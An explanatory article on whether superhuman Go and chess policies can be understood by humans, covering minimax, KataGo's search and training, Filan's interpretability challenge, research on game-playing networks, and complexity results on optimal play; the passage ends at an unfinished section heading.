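# Can humans understand optimal play? Go, chess and the limits of interpretable superhuman policies

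## Rules, policies and optimal play

Optimal play in a game secures the best result a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. The rules of chess or Go fit on a page, and a computer with unlimited time could derive optimal play from them alone, but no real computer has enough time. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have nevertheless become much stronger than any person at both games, and expert players who study them can often confirm that a move works without being able to say why. How far people can learn to explain such moves is a question for computer science and the psychology of expertise. It also matters for AI safety, which aims to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, because some safety plans need a human to understand the system.

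The most famous move of this sort came in March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Go players call this a shoulder hit, and conventional wisdom held that on the fifth line it gives the opponent too much territory underneath. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, told the American Go E-Journal before the third game that the move "really took me by surprise". AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1.

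### States, policies and values

Tic-tac-toe is the easiest game for showing what the basic terms mean. According to *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), it was also the first classic game a computer mastered, in a PhD candidate's 1952 project.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation, here which marks are in which cells and whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move, here putting a mark in an empty cell. The *world model* describes how states change when players take actions. In a game, the world model is the rules. They determine the next state after every move and the result of every finished game, but they don't specify which moves are good.

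A *policy* is anything that picks an action for every state. It could be a table with a row for each of the 5,478 positions that legal play can reach, a formula, a neural network, or a network combined with search (looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing). Even a poor rule, such as "always take the first empty cell", is a policy. The *value* of a state is the result when both sides play as well as possible from there: +1 if X wins, 0 for a draw, −1 if O wins.

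To find values, start from finished games and work backwards. Suppose it is X's turn in this position, where digits mark the empty cells:

```
1  2  X
X  O  O
7  X  O
```

Three moves are open to X, and O has two replies to each, so the whole future of the game fits in six lines.

| X plays | O replies | What happens | Result for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | X takes 7 and completes the left column | +1 |
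| 1 | 7 | X takes 2 and completes the top row | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | O has completed the diagonal | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | X takes 1 and completes the top row | +1 |
| 7 | 1 | O has completed the diagonal | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | X takes 1 and completes the left column | +1 |

O will pick whichever reply is worse for X, so each of X's moves is worth the lower of its two results. Cell 1 is worth +1, while cells 2 and 7 are worth −1. X takes the highest of these, so the value of the position is +1 and the optimal move is cell 1. Cell 2 would win half the time against an opponent who replies at random, but that doesn't raise its value, because a move's value is the result X can guarantee against any opponent.

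Mathematicians call the general procedure *minimax*. Write f(s, a) for the state that the world model gives when a player takes action a in state s. Then the value V(s) is:

- the result itself, if the game is over in s;
- the largest V(f(s, a)) over all legal actions a, if X is to move;
- the smallest V(f(s, a)) over all legal actions a, if O is to move.

An *optimal policy* for X plays, in every state, an action that reaches this largest value. X's own moves then keep the value the same, and O's replies can only keep it the same or raise it, because V is calculated for O's best reply. This guarantees X a final result no worse than V at the start. From the empty tic-tac-toe board, the procedure returns 0, a draw. The same procedure defines optimal play exactly for any game that has no dice or hidden cards and must end, even if no one can carry out the calculation.

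### The rules of Go

Go is played on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, Black first, and stones never move afterwards. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a group survives as long as it touches at least one empty point. A player who fills the last of these points captures the group and removes it from the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, each side then scores its stones plus its territory, the empty points that its stones alone surround. White also receives a bonus for moving second (the *komi*), typically 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a draw. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board. In *go lives*, Lantz equates two stones with roughly one extra move at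 the start. The Korean grandmaster Shin Jin-seo beat the program KataGo by two games to one in 2026 with a two-stone handicap.

A further rule stops players from recapturing the same stones forever. In the Chinese rules as written, no move may recreate a whole-board position that has occurred earlier in the game. Kharma and Schintke (2026) point out in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* that this makes exact analysis much harder, because whether a move is legal depends on the entire history of the game. Two games that reach the same board position may therefore be in different states with different values.

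### How AlphaGo and KataGo choose a move

AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose parameters are adjusted by training on examples. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, a "policy network" selects the next move and a "value network" predicts the winner. KataGo, an open-source program introduced in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), combines the two in one network with separate outputs. For any position, one output gives a probability to each legal move and the other estimates the chance of winning. The term "policy network" can mislead because, although the network alone is a policy, the policy that plays the matches is the network and the search together.

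The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position by repeated *playouts*. Each playout starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N ÷ (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimate over all the positions the search has examined beyond c, so it changes as the search proceeds, unlike the exact value above. P(c) is the probability that the network gives to c, N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through c, and N is the total over c and its alternatives. When a playout leaves the known tree, the search adds the new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path before starting the next playout. The average steers playouts towards moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which favours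 moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. After hundreds or thousands of playouts, the program essentially plays the move with the most playouts.

The bonus helps explain how a program can choose a move like move 37. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Redmond, relaying what a DeepMind programmer had found in the files, said the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search until the analysis of variations made it the first choice. In KataGo's formula, an untried move to which the network gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 1.1 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.011 after 10,000 playouts. A move with probability one half that has already had 5,000 playouts has the same bonus. KataGo also starts an untried move at up to 0.2 below the estimate for the current position, so in a match the unlikely move would wait much longer than 10,000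 playouts for its first. It would eventually get one because the bonus keeps growing and the deduction does not. A good result would then raise the move's average, and more playouts would follow.

KataGo's network learns from the program's own search. It begins with random parameters, so it plays at random. The program plays games against itself, and positions in which it runs a full search become training examples with two targets: the share of playouts that each move received, and who won the game. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on both. Search usually improves on the network's raw proposals, so a network trained to match the search becomes stronger, which makes the next search better. During self-play, Wu adds random noise to the proposals for the current move so that the search tries moves the network would pass over. He also trains the network to predict who will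 own each point at the end of the game, because the result alone doesn't show where on the board the game was lost. The main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

AlphaGo first trained on games by human experts, then played against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play, as KataGo did. The designers gave all three programs the exact rules, which the programs used as a world model to generate positions during search and to score finished games. Everything else about how to play is in the trained parameters. The programs output a move, a list of probabilities and an estimated chance of winning, and no step requires a reason that a person could read.

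### Superhuman and optimal

A *superhuman policy* beats the best humans, which is a much weaker property than optimality. AlphaGo Master was superhuman but still far from optimal. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 and won all its games against other leading professionals. Ke Jie concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, a result that Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, call astonishing.

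To compare a program with perfect play, researchers need positions where perfect play can be computed. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small separate fights, so an exact solver can find every winning move. In each of 22 textbook puzzles, White wins by half a point with correct play. Using a strong network and 100 playouts, KataGo found a winning move in about 74% of them. With more playouts, up to 102,400, its success rate rose and then fell back. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo used nearly all its later playouts on a losing move and never rated the right one as a win. KataGo also played whole games against the solver from won positions, most of them easier than the textbook puzzles. In the harder of the two sets of positions, it kept the win 90.8% of the time.

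These puzzles are decided by the smallest possible margin, so the figures don't show how often KataGo makes mistakes in ordinary games. They do show that the errors exist, and that extra search can fail to remove them or even introduce them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes policies trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. Husna and Müller cite win rates for these policies of over 99% against KataGo without search and over 97% against KataGo with some search.

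Nobody has an exact solver for the full board, which has 361 points. Kharma and Schintke define the value of an empty board as Black's winning margin under optimal play. They establish it with two computer proofs, one that Black can secure at least that margin and one that White can hold Black to it. (If Black wins the whole board, only the first proof is needed, since no margin can be larger.) Black wins by all 25 points on a 5×5 board but by only 4 on 5×6. Small differences in the rules can change the margin a lot. An earlier solver, which let a pass lift the ban on recapture, found that Black wins the 4×7 board by 28 points, but the margin is 12 when repeated positions are banned. A policy that is optimal for one exact world model can therefore be suboptimal for a slightly different one. As of October 2026, such proofs reach boards of 30 points, and Kharma and Schintke judge even 6×6 beyond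 reach without a qualitative advance.

The opening books that KataGo's developers publish for small boards fall between proof and ordinary strong play. The developers suspect that most of the preferred lines in their 7×7 book are optimal but have no proof, and they describe the 9×9 book as a compilation of a strong program's opinions. When they enlarged the 9×9 book in February 2026, its evaluations of some lines several moves into the game changed from a draw to a win or loss, or the reverse. With perfect play, every position is a win, a loss or, if the komi is a whole number, a draw. An estimated winning chance of 60% therefore measures the program's uncertainty, and on 9×9 such estimates appear as early as the second move.

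Move 37 has only this kind of support. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) presents KataGo's analysis of the game, in which KataGo would make one other exchange first and then play the same move. This is good evidence that the move was strong, since KataGo learned Go without any human or AlphaGo games to copy, but nobody knows whether it was optimal.

Why can optimal play be beyond human understanding when the rules that define it are so short? And what does this mean for safety plans that require a human to understand the policy that acts in the world?

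## What it can mean to understand a policy

Both questions use the word "understand", which covers several different abilities. A programmer can know every line of KataGo's code and still lose to a strong amateur, who in turn may have no idea how the program works. At least five abilities go by the name:

- Knowing the *procedure* means being able to state the steps that produce the policy, and the data those steps use, precisely enough for someone else to rebuild it.
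- *Prediction* means being able to say, for any state, which action the policy will take, without running the policy or a copy of it.
- *Unaided play* means getting results as good as the policy's without a machine, in the time a normal game allows. The moves may differ from the policy's.
- *Explanation on request* means being able to get, for any single move, a correct reason that a person can follow. A machine may supply it.
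- Knowing a *general fact* means knowing something that holds across a whole class of states, for example that the policy never loses a certain kind of position.

Someone who could work out in their head which move KataGo would make in every position could play as well as KataGo by making those moves. But someone who played equally well might not be able to predict KataGo's moves, because a position often has several equally good ones.

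Explaining a move can also mean saying why the program chose it or saying why it wins. KataGo may choose a move because its network gives it a high probability, while the move wins because of a capture twenty moves later. Players usually want the second kind of explanation, and safety researchers often want the first.

### Four policies compared

| | Optimal tic-tac-toe | Square-root routine | Chess endgame table | KataGo |
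|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prediction | yes, given the tie-break rule | all but the last digits | only in simple endings | only along memorised lines |
| Unaided play | yes | yes, slowly | only in simple endings | no |
| Explanation on request | yes | yes | for short wins | in part |
| General fact | never loses | error shrinks at a known rate | wins every won position | little about winning |

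In the tic-tac-toe position analysed earlier, cell 1 was X's only winning move because a mark there blocks O's diagonal and threatens to complete both the top row and the left column, and O can stop only one of them. Even in tic-tac-toe, though, knowing which moves are best isn't always enough to predict a program's move. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with best play, so a minimax program needs a further rule to choose among them, such as taking the lowest-numbered of its best cells. Someone who always opens in the centre can play as well as that program, but will mispredict its first move every time if they expect it to open as they do.

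The square-root routine comes from Donald Hobson, who used it in 2021 to ask what "fully understanding" an algorithm could mean. It is a policy in a loose sense, with a number *a* as the state and an answer as the action. The usual method, Newton–Raphson, starts from a guess x and replaces it with the average of x and a ÷ x. For a = 2 and a first guess of 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.414216, and the fourth step agrees with √2 to eleven decimal places. A line of algebra explains the speed:

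(x + a ÷ x) ÷ 2 − √a = (x − √a)² ÷ 2x

Each new error is the square of the old one divided by 2x, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at every step once the estimate is close. We can know that this holds for every positive *a* without running the routine. But a real computer stores a limited number of binary digits and rounds at each step, so a person has to imitate the computer, rounding included, to predict the last digit. Hobson asked whether full understanding requires imitating the computer, or the proof of convergence, or the details of how the machine stores numbers, or only the observation that five steps seem to be enough in practice. The answer depends on the purpose. An engineer who relies on the routine needs the general fact about its error and can ignore the last digit.

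A person can understand how a policy was made without being able to play as well as it does or follow the reasons for its moves. The program that builds a chess endgame table works backwards from checkmate, and its programmer understands every step. This construction guarantees that a policy following a table of the number of moves to mate wins every won position and never loses a drawn one, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Yet neither the programmer nor a grandmaster can play the difficult endings as well as the table. When mate is three moves away, a person can understand why the table's move works by checking every reply. When mate is hundreds of moves away, the tree of replies is still a correct explanation, but nobody could follow it.

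KataGo's code and parameters are public, so anyone can obtain its procedure for choosing moves. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that people know the mathematics but not what the individual parameters do.

People can predict a program's moves in some positions but not others. In the second game of the 2026 match, KataGo chose a long corner sequence of a kind that human players learned from Go programs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed more than 50 moves of it without error. According to Morse, Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo beforehand. Sometimes even a second copy of the program can't predict the first, because the search is slightly random. Morse called KataGo's choice on move 3 of the first game astoundingly unlikely for a program with those settings.

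Before his match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo said that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. After winning, he told reporters he still couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports.

Morse studies by testing his theories on KataGo. He might expect a line of play to gain half a point, try it, and see the program's estimate fall by three points. He then has to work out the reason himself. He can look at the continuations the search explored, but unlike in tic-tac-toe, where every line ends in a finished game, these usually end in an estimate from the network, with no reasons attached.

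A language model might supply the missing words, but its explanations would need an independent check. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested a model that recommends Go moves and writes analyses of them, after training it further on human commentary and the names of common moves. An *atari* is a move that leaves an enemy group with a single adjacent empty point, so that the next move can capture it. The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone, so that the same move is atari in one position and not in the other. The model got both right in 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it called the move atari both times. The mistake also went along with bad judgement. When the move wasn't atari, a much better move was available elsewhere. The model clearly preferred one of the two moves in only 8.7% of these cases, and then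 it chose the worse one about four times in five. The test covers only one model, with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest of 2026, but it shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong about the stones on the board.

General facts about KataGo's strength are hard to establish. It never plays an illegal move, but that is because the rules limit its search to legal moves, not because of the network. Even the claim that it never loses to an unaided human on even terms is false. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers who found its weakness, beat a strong version that was searching 100,000 positions a move (see *Human games*). He had studied the attacking program's games beforehand but had no computer help during play.

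The weakness concerns groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's creator David Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the usual rule of thumb for whether a group is safe fails for rings. After training on many more examples, KataGo judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. Wu still expects some combination of features to defeat it, because there are too many combinations to cover with examples.

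### Filan's challenge

In *Challenge*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan (2021) invited people to "know everything that the best go bot knows about go". He wrote that, on several views, people need to understand the computation inside neural networks to build human-level AI without disaster, and that at the time they basically didn't. Trying to "understand understanding" in the abstract seemed hard to him, and a Go program made the problem concrete.

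The winner of Filan's challenge must know everything a Go program knows about the game. The program must be the best currently available, or one whose strength is statistically hard to tell apart from it. Filan also offered a "silver medal" for understanding any program that was the best at some point after his post. Anyone who finds the existing programs too hard to understand may build an easier one, provided it is also the best.

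Filan gave two examples of what a winner could do. One was to say, without testing it, how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who mirrors its moves. This requires predicting the program's play, or at least knowing a general fact about how it responds to one kind of opponent. The other was to write a new program that plays just like the original "without copying over all the numbers". KataGo's developers can't do that, even though they have the procedure, because they have most of it only as numbers.

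He chose Go partly because its programs plan ahead, while most work on interpreting networks dealt with ones that recognise things. The challenge also forces people to settle what it means for a network to know something, and it has a deadline, since the programs keep improving. KataGo's public training run, which began in November 2020, has produced more than 106 million games and 958 networks. In August 2026 it switched to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, so anyone who had just finished explaining the previous type would no longer have understood the best program.

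### The replies

Most replies were sceptical, and the sceptics had different kinds of understanding in mind. Filan responded by listing several claims and asking which ones people accepted. These included the claims that the challenge is approximately impossible and that nobody could know everything a Go program knows "without essentially being that go bot". The commenter chasmani accepted the second claim for humans, and others argued for something close to it. ACrackedPot wrote that a game the network lost in training may survive only as a 1% change in the strength of one connection. To use that fact, a person would have to run the whole network, and would then be getting the move from the program instead of knowing it.

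This argument assumes that knowing everything means exact prediction. Hobson pointed out that two networks trained in the same way from different random starting numbers will play about equally well but choose different moves in many positions. Exact prediction would require knowing these differences, which come from chance and teach nothing about Go. As he put it, "You can't rederive from first principles what was never derived from first principles." Another commenter compared exact prediction to copying Michael Jordan's every move in new situations, when even matching his statistics would be hard. Filan said he would also accept an inexact description of the program's responses if it captured all the relevant details. The commenter gjm thought some of the fine detail might be mere implementation. A person can know that KataGo values a certain shape, and that nearby enemy stones lower its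 value, without reproducing the exact calculation.

The objection from a commenter called interstice survives that concession. It is aimed at anyone who wants to play as well as the program or to write an equally strong one from scratch. Much of the program's knowledge, interstice suggested, could be a weighted sum of some 20,000 features of the board that happens to predict who wins:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀₀₀₀f₂₀₀₀₀

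Each f is a feature, perhaps a local pattern of stones, and each w is a weight set by training. The formula is clear, but there may be no shorter one that gives nearly the same scores, in which case there is no principle behind the weights for a person to learn. Someone who has the formula does have the procedure, and interstice allowed that the challenge might be more doable if this counts as understanding. Hobson similarly worried that the program might hold a huge list of rules of the form "in this situation, move here". Filan doubted this, because networks that memorise random data have different learning curves from ordinary ones. That is some evidence against a plain list, but it doesn't rule out a long weighted sum.

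A follow-up comment raised endgame tables as an even more pointed case and asked what there is to understand in them beyond the algorithm that builds them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the tables are fairly straightforward if the goal is "lazy". This goal requires only a machine that can answer any question about what the model knows, or a possibly gigantic object that a person can read any part of without holding the whole in mind. For a table, a typical answer would be "position X is a win for White".

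This is close to explanation on request but weaker, since an answer can be true without giving a reason. Another commenter, Nisan, wanted the reasons too, from a system that correctly explains any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it. He didn't believe he could know all of it at once. The commenter adamShimi noted that the user still has to think of the right question. This is a limit when nobody suspects the important fact. Before 2022, for example, few people would have thought to ask KataGo about ring-shaped groups.

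Filan also bet that a Go professional could come to know everything the program does. After adamShimi objected that a massive transcript of its knowledge would probably be unusable, Nisan turned the bet into a test of whether that knowledge can be compressed into something like a one-year course for professionals. He was optimistic because a course can leave out information that isn't knowledge and can use concepts that professionals already have. The test assumes that understanding shows up as unaided play, so it can easily be scored by having graduates play the program. The evidence so far is discouraging for the claim that a professional could learn everything the program knows, since the world's best player still needs a handicap after ten years of study with such programs.

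Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, asked Filan to restate the challenge without the word "know". He thought some versions were wildly unmanageable, like converting an athlete's instincts into a set of propositions. He said that if the propositions had to cover all the instincts, Filan was in effect asking people to revive the old style of AI built from hand-written rules. Filan accepted that they would have to cover the instincts, but said they could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". He would have been surprised if the work took fewer than ten person-years, and said it would need a "massive heroic effort". He added an eighth claim to his list, that nobody should issue such a challenge without a good definition of what it means for a Go program to know things.

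### Answers since 2021

Nobody has met Filan's conditions, but there has been some progress on the missing definition. Ngo had proposed that knowing something means having a mental model that fits reality fairly well and from which the fact is fairly easy to extract. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to a network that predicts legal moves in a board game from the record of earlier moves. Researchers can reconstruct the board from the network's internal activity. When they alter that activity but not the input, the predicted moves change to fit the altered board. By this standard the network has a working model of the board, although the paper calls the model "illegible to humans". People can therefore establish that a network knows something without being able to read the model it uses.

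Even with a definition, it can be unclear what a network knows. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess network by turning the activity of its middle layers into moves. In some puzzles the middle layers find the winning move, but the network outputs a different one because a learned preference for safe play overrides it. The researchers recovered most of these solutions by weakening that preference inside the network. Someone who read only the middle layers would conclude that the network knows the winning move, and would wrongly predict that it plays it.

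The fullest account of a planning network is for Sokoban, a much simpler game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network stores and extends its plans in this game. The original network failed on a 40-by-40 level because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers strengthened the weights that carry the plan forward, and the network solved the level. Using an explanation to choose which weights to change, and correctly predicting the effect, is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible story about the moves.

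*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) explained how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, handles *ladders*. A ladder is a staircase-shaped chase across the board that ends in a capture unless the defender already has a stone in its path. On 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the chasing move a typical probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when a stone blocked it. Du traced most of this difference to a small set of components, especially one early channel. She thought the techniques of the time almost certainly could not provide a general explanation of the whole network.

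A commenter on her post gives a reason it might stay long even with better techniques. Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect that a very large group is one move from capture, a mistake that a general method for counting the group's adjacent empty points would avoid. The commenter concludes that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that work almost all the time. This fits interstice's picture of knowledge with no short form, at least for one basic skill, but it doesn't settle whether strong policies have to be like that or training just happens to find ones that are.

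## Why simple rules can have optimal play that no one can follow

Perfect play needs no heuristics, whether or not trained networks have to rely on many of them. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, a short online essay, describes a perfect chess player in one paragraph. The player builds the tree of every possible game, then works backwards from the finished games to the start, as in the tic-tac-toe example. By Zermelo's theorem, in any game to which this minimax procedure applies, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

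Almost anyone can understand this program. On a large enough computer it would beat or draw with every opponent (unless the opponent had a forced win from the start), but nobody would understand its moves because the game tree grows too fast. Chess has 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three. According to the essay, the opponent is really beaten by the giant look-up table that the tiny program unfolds into, and a person would have to fit that whole table in their head to interpret it.

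This is right about the moves, but a person can know without reading the tree that the program never throws away a win, as with an endgame table.

### Short programs that run for a long time

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program can do much better than storing the results and printing them. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, since a translator can be added to any program.

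By this measure, a complete table of perfect chess is simple, however many entries it has, because a page of code can generate it. A comment on the essay points out that this depends on how the program breaks ties. If it always takes the alphabetically first of several equally good moves, the table stays simple, but if it tosses a coin, the table also contains the results of all the tosses and its complexity becomes huge. Either way, the short program does not help a person understand the moves.

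Kolmogorov complexity leaves out how long the program runs. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, recommends a measure that includes running time, called *logical depth*. An object is deep if producing it from a concise description takes a long computation. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because no program for them is much shorter than one that lists them, and that program is quick. The second million digits of pi look random but might be deep, because the only known short programs for them are slow.

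The exact definition assumes a computer that runs randomly typed programs. A program of L bits has probability 1/2^L, so shorter programs are more likely. An object is "t deep with b bits of confidence" if the programs that produce it within t steps account for less than 1/2^b of the total probability of producing it.

Consider a list of the best moves in a million Go positions, where a simple rule picks the positions and ties go to the lowest-numbered point. There are 361 points and a pass, so each move takes about 8.5 bits, and a program that just contains the list is about 8.5 million bits long and finishes almost at once. A program that contains the rules and minimax might take ten thousand bits, but no physical computer could finish running it. Suppose that no program faster than minimax is much shorter than the list. The faster programs then account for roughly 1/2^8,490,000 of the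 probability that a random program produces the list, so the list's logical depth is about the running time of minimax.

Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a quick computation is very unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep. The rules of Go are shallow, so if perfect play is deep, no quick calculation by a computer or a person can derive it from the rules alone. Training and study avoid this limit only by doing the long computation in advance. KataGo's parameters store the results of millions of games, and a professional who studies with KataGo benefits from some of that work.

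Nobody knows whether perfect Go on the standard board is deep. There is no general method for computing depth, and a list that seems to need a slow program might have a quick one that nobody has found. Bennett makes the same reservation about pi. Showing that something is deep requires a proof that no equally simple program produces it faster.

### The size of Go

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. An arrangement is legal only if every group of stones touches an empty point. A 2×2 board has 81 arrangements, of which 57 are legal. The other 24 are the 16 full boards and 8 in which a stone has an enemy stone on both sides. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, counted the legal positions on the standard board exactly. There are about 2.08 × 10^170, or 1.2% of all arrangements.

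Go has far more possible games than positions. Tromp found that the 2×2 board has only 57 positions but allows 386,356,909,593 different games when players may not repeat a position.

Nobody could list 10^170 positions, so the researchers used a program that counts them in groups. It fills the board one point at a time and records only the border of the filled part: the colours along it, which of its stones still need an empty neighbour, and which of those stones connect to each other. Two partly filled boards with the same border have exactly the same legal completions, so the program counts them together. It never has to distinguish more than about 363 billion kinds of border, but the final computation still took over 250,000 processor-hours.

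If a similar shortcut existed for the value of a position, perfect play would be easy. The border is enough to determine whether a position is legal, but it gives almost no information about who is winning, because the filled parts behind two identical borders can contain quite different territories and fights.

Some games have such a shortcut, so size alone can't explain why perfect play is hard. *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (Fraenkel, 1996) describes a game called Scoring, in which two players take turns subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from a score and whoever reaches zero wins. A player wins by always leaving a multiple of 4. From 1,000,003, a player subtracts 3 and can then restore a multiple of 4 after every move the opponent makes. A score with a hundred digits has more positions below it than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet finding the right move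 takes one division. In 2006 Fraenkel used Nim, another game with a short perfect rule, to refute the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves.

### What the exponential-time theorems prove

Perhaps chess and Go have a rule like this that everyone has missed. To study the possibility, researchers let the board grow to n by n points or squares and ask how hard it is to decide whether the player to move has a winning strategy in a given position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein answered this in 1981 for a version of chess with one king a side, more of the other pieces as the board grows, and no fifty-move rule. J. M. Robson answered it for Go in 1983, under Japanese rules. These forbid a player to retake at once in a *ko*, a spot where two players could otherwise capture single stones back and forth forever, but they allow longer cycles.

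Chess and Go, generalized to boards of any size, are both *complete for exponential time*. This means that a computer can determine whether the player to move can force a win by working backwards through all the positions, in a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board. It also means that any question a program can answer in exponential time can be translated quickly into a position where the player to move can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. Chess and Go are therefore at least as hard as every question of this kind.

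It follows that no general rule can determine who is winning in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n.

1. Some questions take exponential time no matter who writes the program. Here is one, about any program p whose text is n characters long: if p receives its own text as input, does it answer "no" within 2^n steps? A computer can find out by running p and counting. Suppose a fast program q could also find out. Its author can pad it with comments until its running time is below 2^n. Now give q its own text. If q answers "no", the correct answer is "yes". If q answers "yes", the correct answer is "no". So q can't exist.
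2. Suppose there were a fast rule for saying who wins in Go. Anyone could then take the question in step 1, translate it into a Go position, apply the rule and read off the answer.
3. The translation is fast and the rule is fast, so this would be a fast program for a question that has none. The rule can't exist either.

Unlike most results about hard problems, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Games can be so hard partly because there is an opponent. Claiming a win for Black means claiming that Black has a move such that, for every reply by White, Black has another move, and so on. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a maze by walking it, but a proposed win in Go has to cover every reply, and under Japanese rules the game can last exponentially many moves.

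A perfect policy could choose a move without determining who is winning, and Fraenkel treats these as separate tasks. The theorem does not quite exclude a fast policy of this sort. Letting the policy play both sides would show who is winning. This might take exponentially many moves, but it would need little memory, because the computer stores only the current position and a counter. A fast perfect policy would therefore mean that every question answerable in exponential time can be answered with a modest amount of memory. Most theorists think this is false, but no one has proved it.

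The difficulty of optimal play also depends on rules that hardly matter in ordinary games. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) reviews the known results and adds a new one.

| Game on an n × n board | Difficulty of saying who wins |
|---|---|
| Chess with a draw after a long run without progress | complete for polynomial memory |
| Chess without such a draw | complete for exponential time |
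| Chess with repeated positions banned | complete for exponential memory |
| Go under Japanese rules | complete for exponential time |
| Go with repeated positions banned, given a compact record of earlier ones | complete for exponential memory |
| Go with repeated positions banned, given only the board | open |

A ban on repetition guarantees that the game ends, but it makes chess harder because the players must keep track of every earlier position. Robson's theorem doesn't carry over to Go with this ban, which is part of the Chinese rules that AlphaGo and Lee Sedol used. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of game complexity, notes that both halves of his proof rely on the Japanese rules. Robson raised the question of the Chinese rules in the 1980s, and Bläser and Czerner made the first progress on it in more than 40 years. They add the game's history to the position as a circuit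 that checks whether a given board has already occurred. With this addition, it is again certain that no fast rule for optimal play exists.

In 1980, Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved a weaker result for Chinese rules without a history. Their proof, which doesn't involve kos, shows that Go is at least as hard as any question answerable with polynomial memory. Theorists conjecture that the hardest of these questions have no fast general solution. Even deciding whether a ladder works is this hard when the board can be any size, though beginners learn to read simple ladders.

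### What the theorems leave open

These theorems don't prove that perfect play is hard on the 19×19 board, because they concern how fast the work grows with the board size n. For any single board size, a finite table of perfect moves exists, and looking up an entry takes a fixed time. The theorems also don't rule out that, for each board size, a modest amount of data and a fast program could together give perfect play. A trained network's weights are data of this kind, though they may not give perfect play. Theorists doubt that a modest amount of data is enough for every board size, but this hasn't been proved either.

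The theorems are also about the worst positions, so a rule could be fast in nearly every position and still fail in a few strange ones like those in the proofs. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein doubted that players could reach their positions from any reasonable start. Bläser and Czerner's positions can arise through legal play, but that doesn't make them likely. A player who starts from the empty board needs good replies only in positions that can come up against their own policy, and a clever policy might avoid the hard ones. Black has an easily memorised winning strategy in Maharajah and the Sepoys, a chess variant on the ordinary 8×8 board in which a full army faces a single powerful piece.

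The theorems are about perfect play, so they put no limit on how strong or how simple an imperfect policy can be.

So a short perfect rule for ordinary chess or Go remains possible, though Fraenkel thinks the theorem makes an easy strategy for chess unlikely. Practical evidence supports this view. People have studied Go for thousands of years, and for the last ten years with programs much stronger than themselves, without finding a rule like the multiples of 4 in Scoring.

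### The human window

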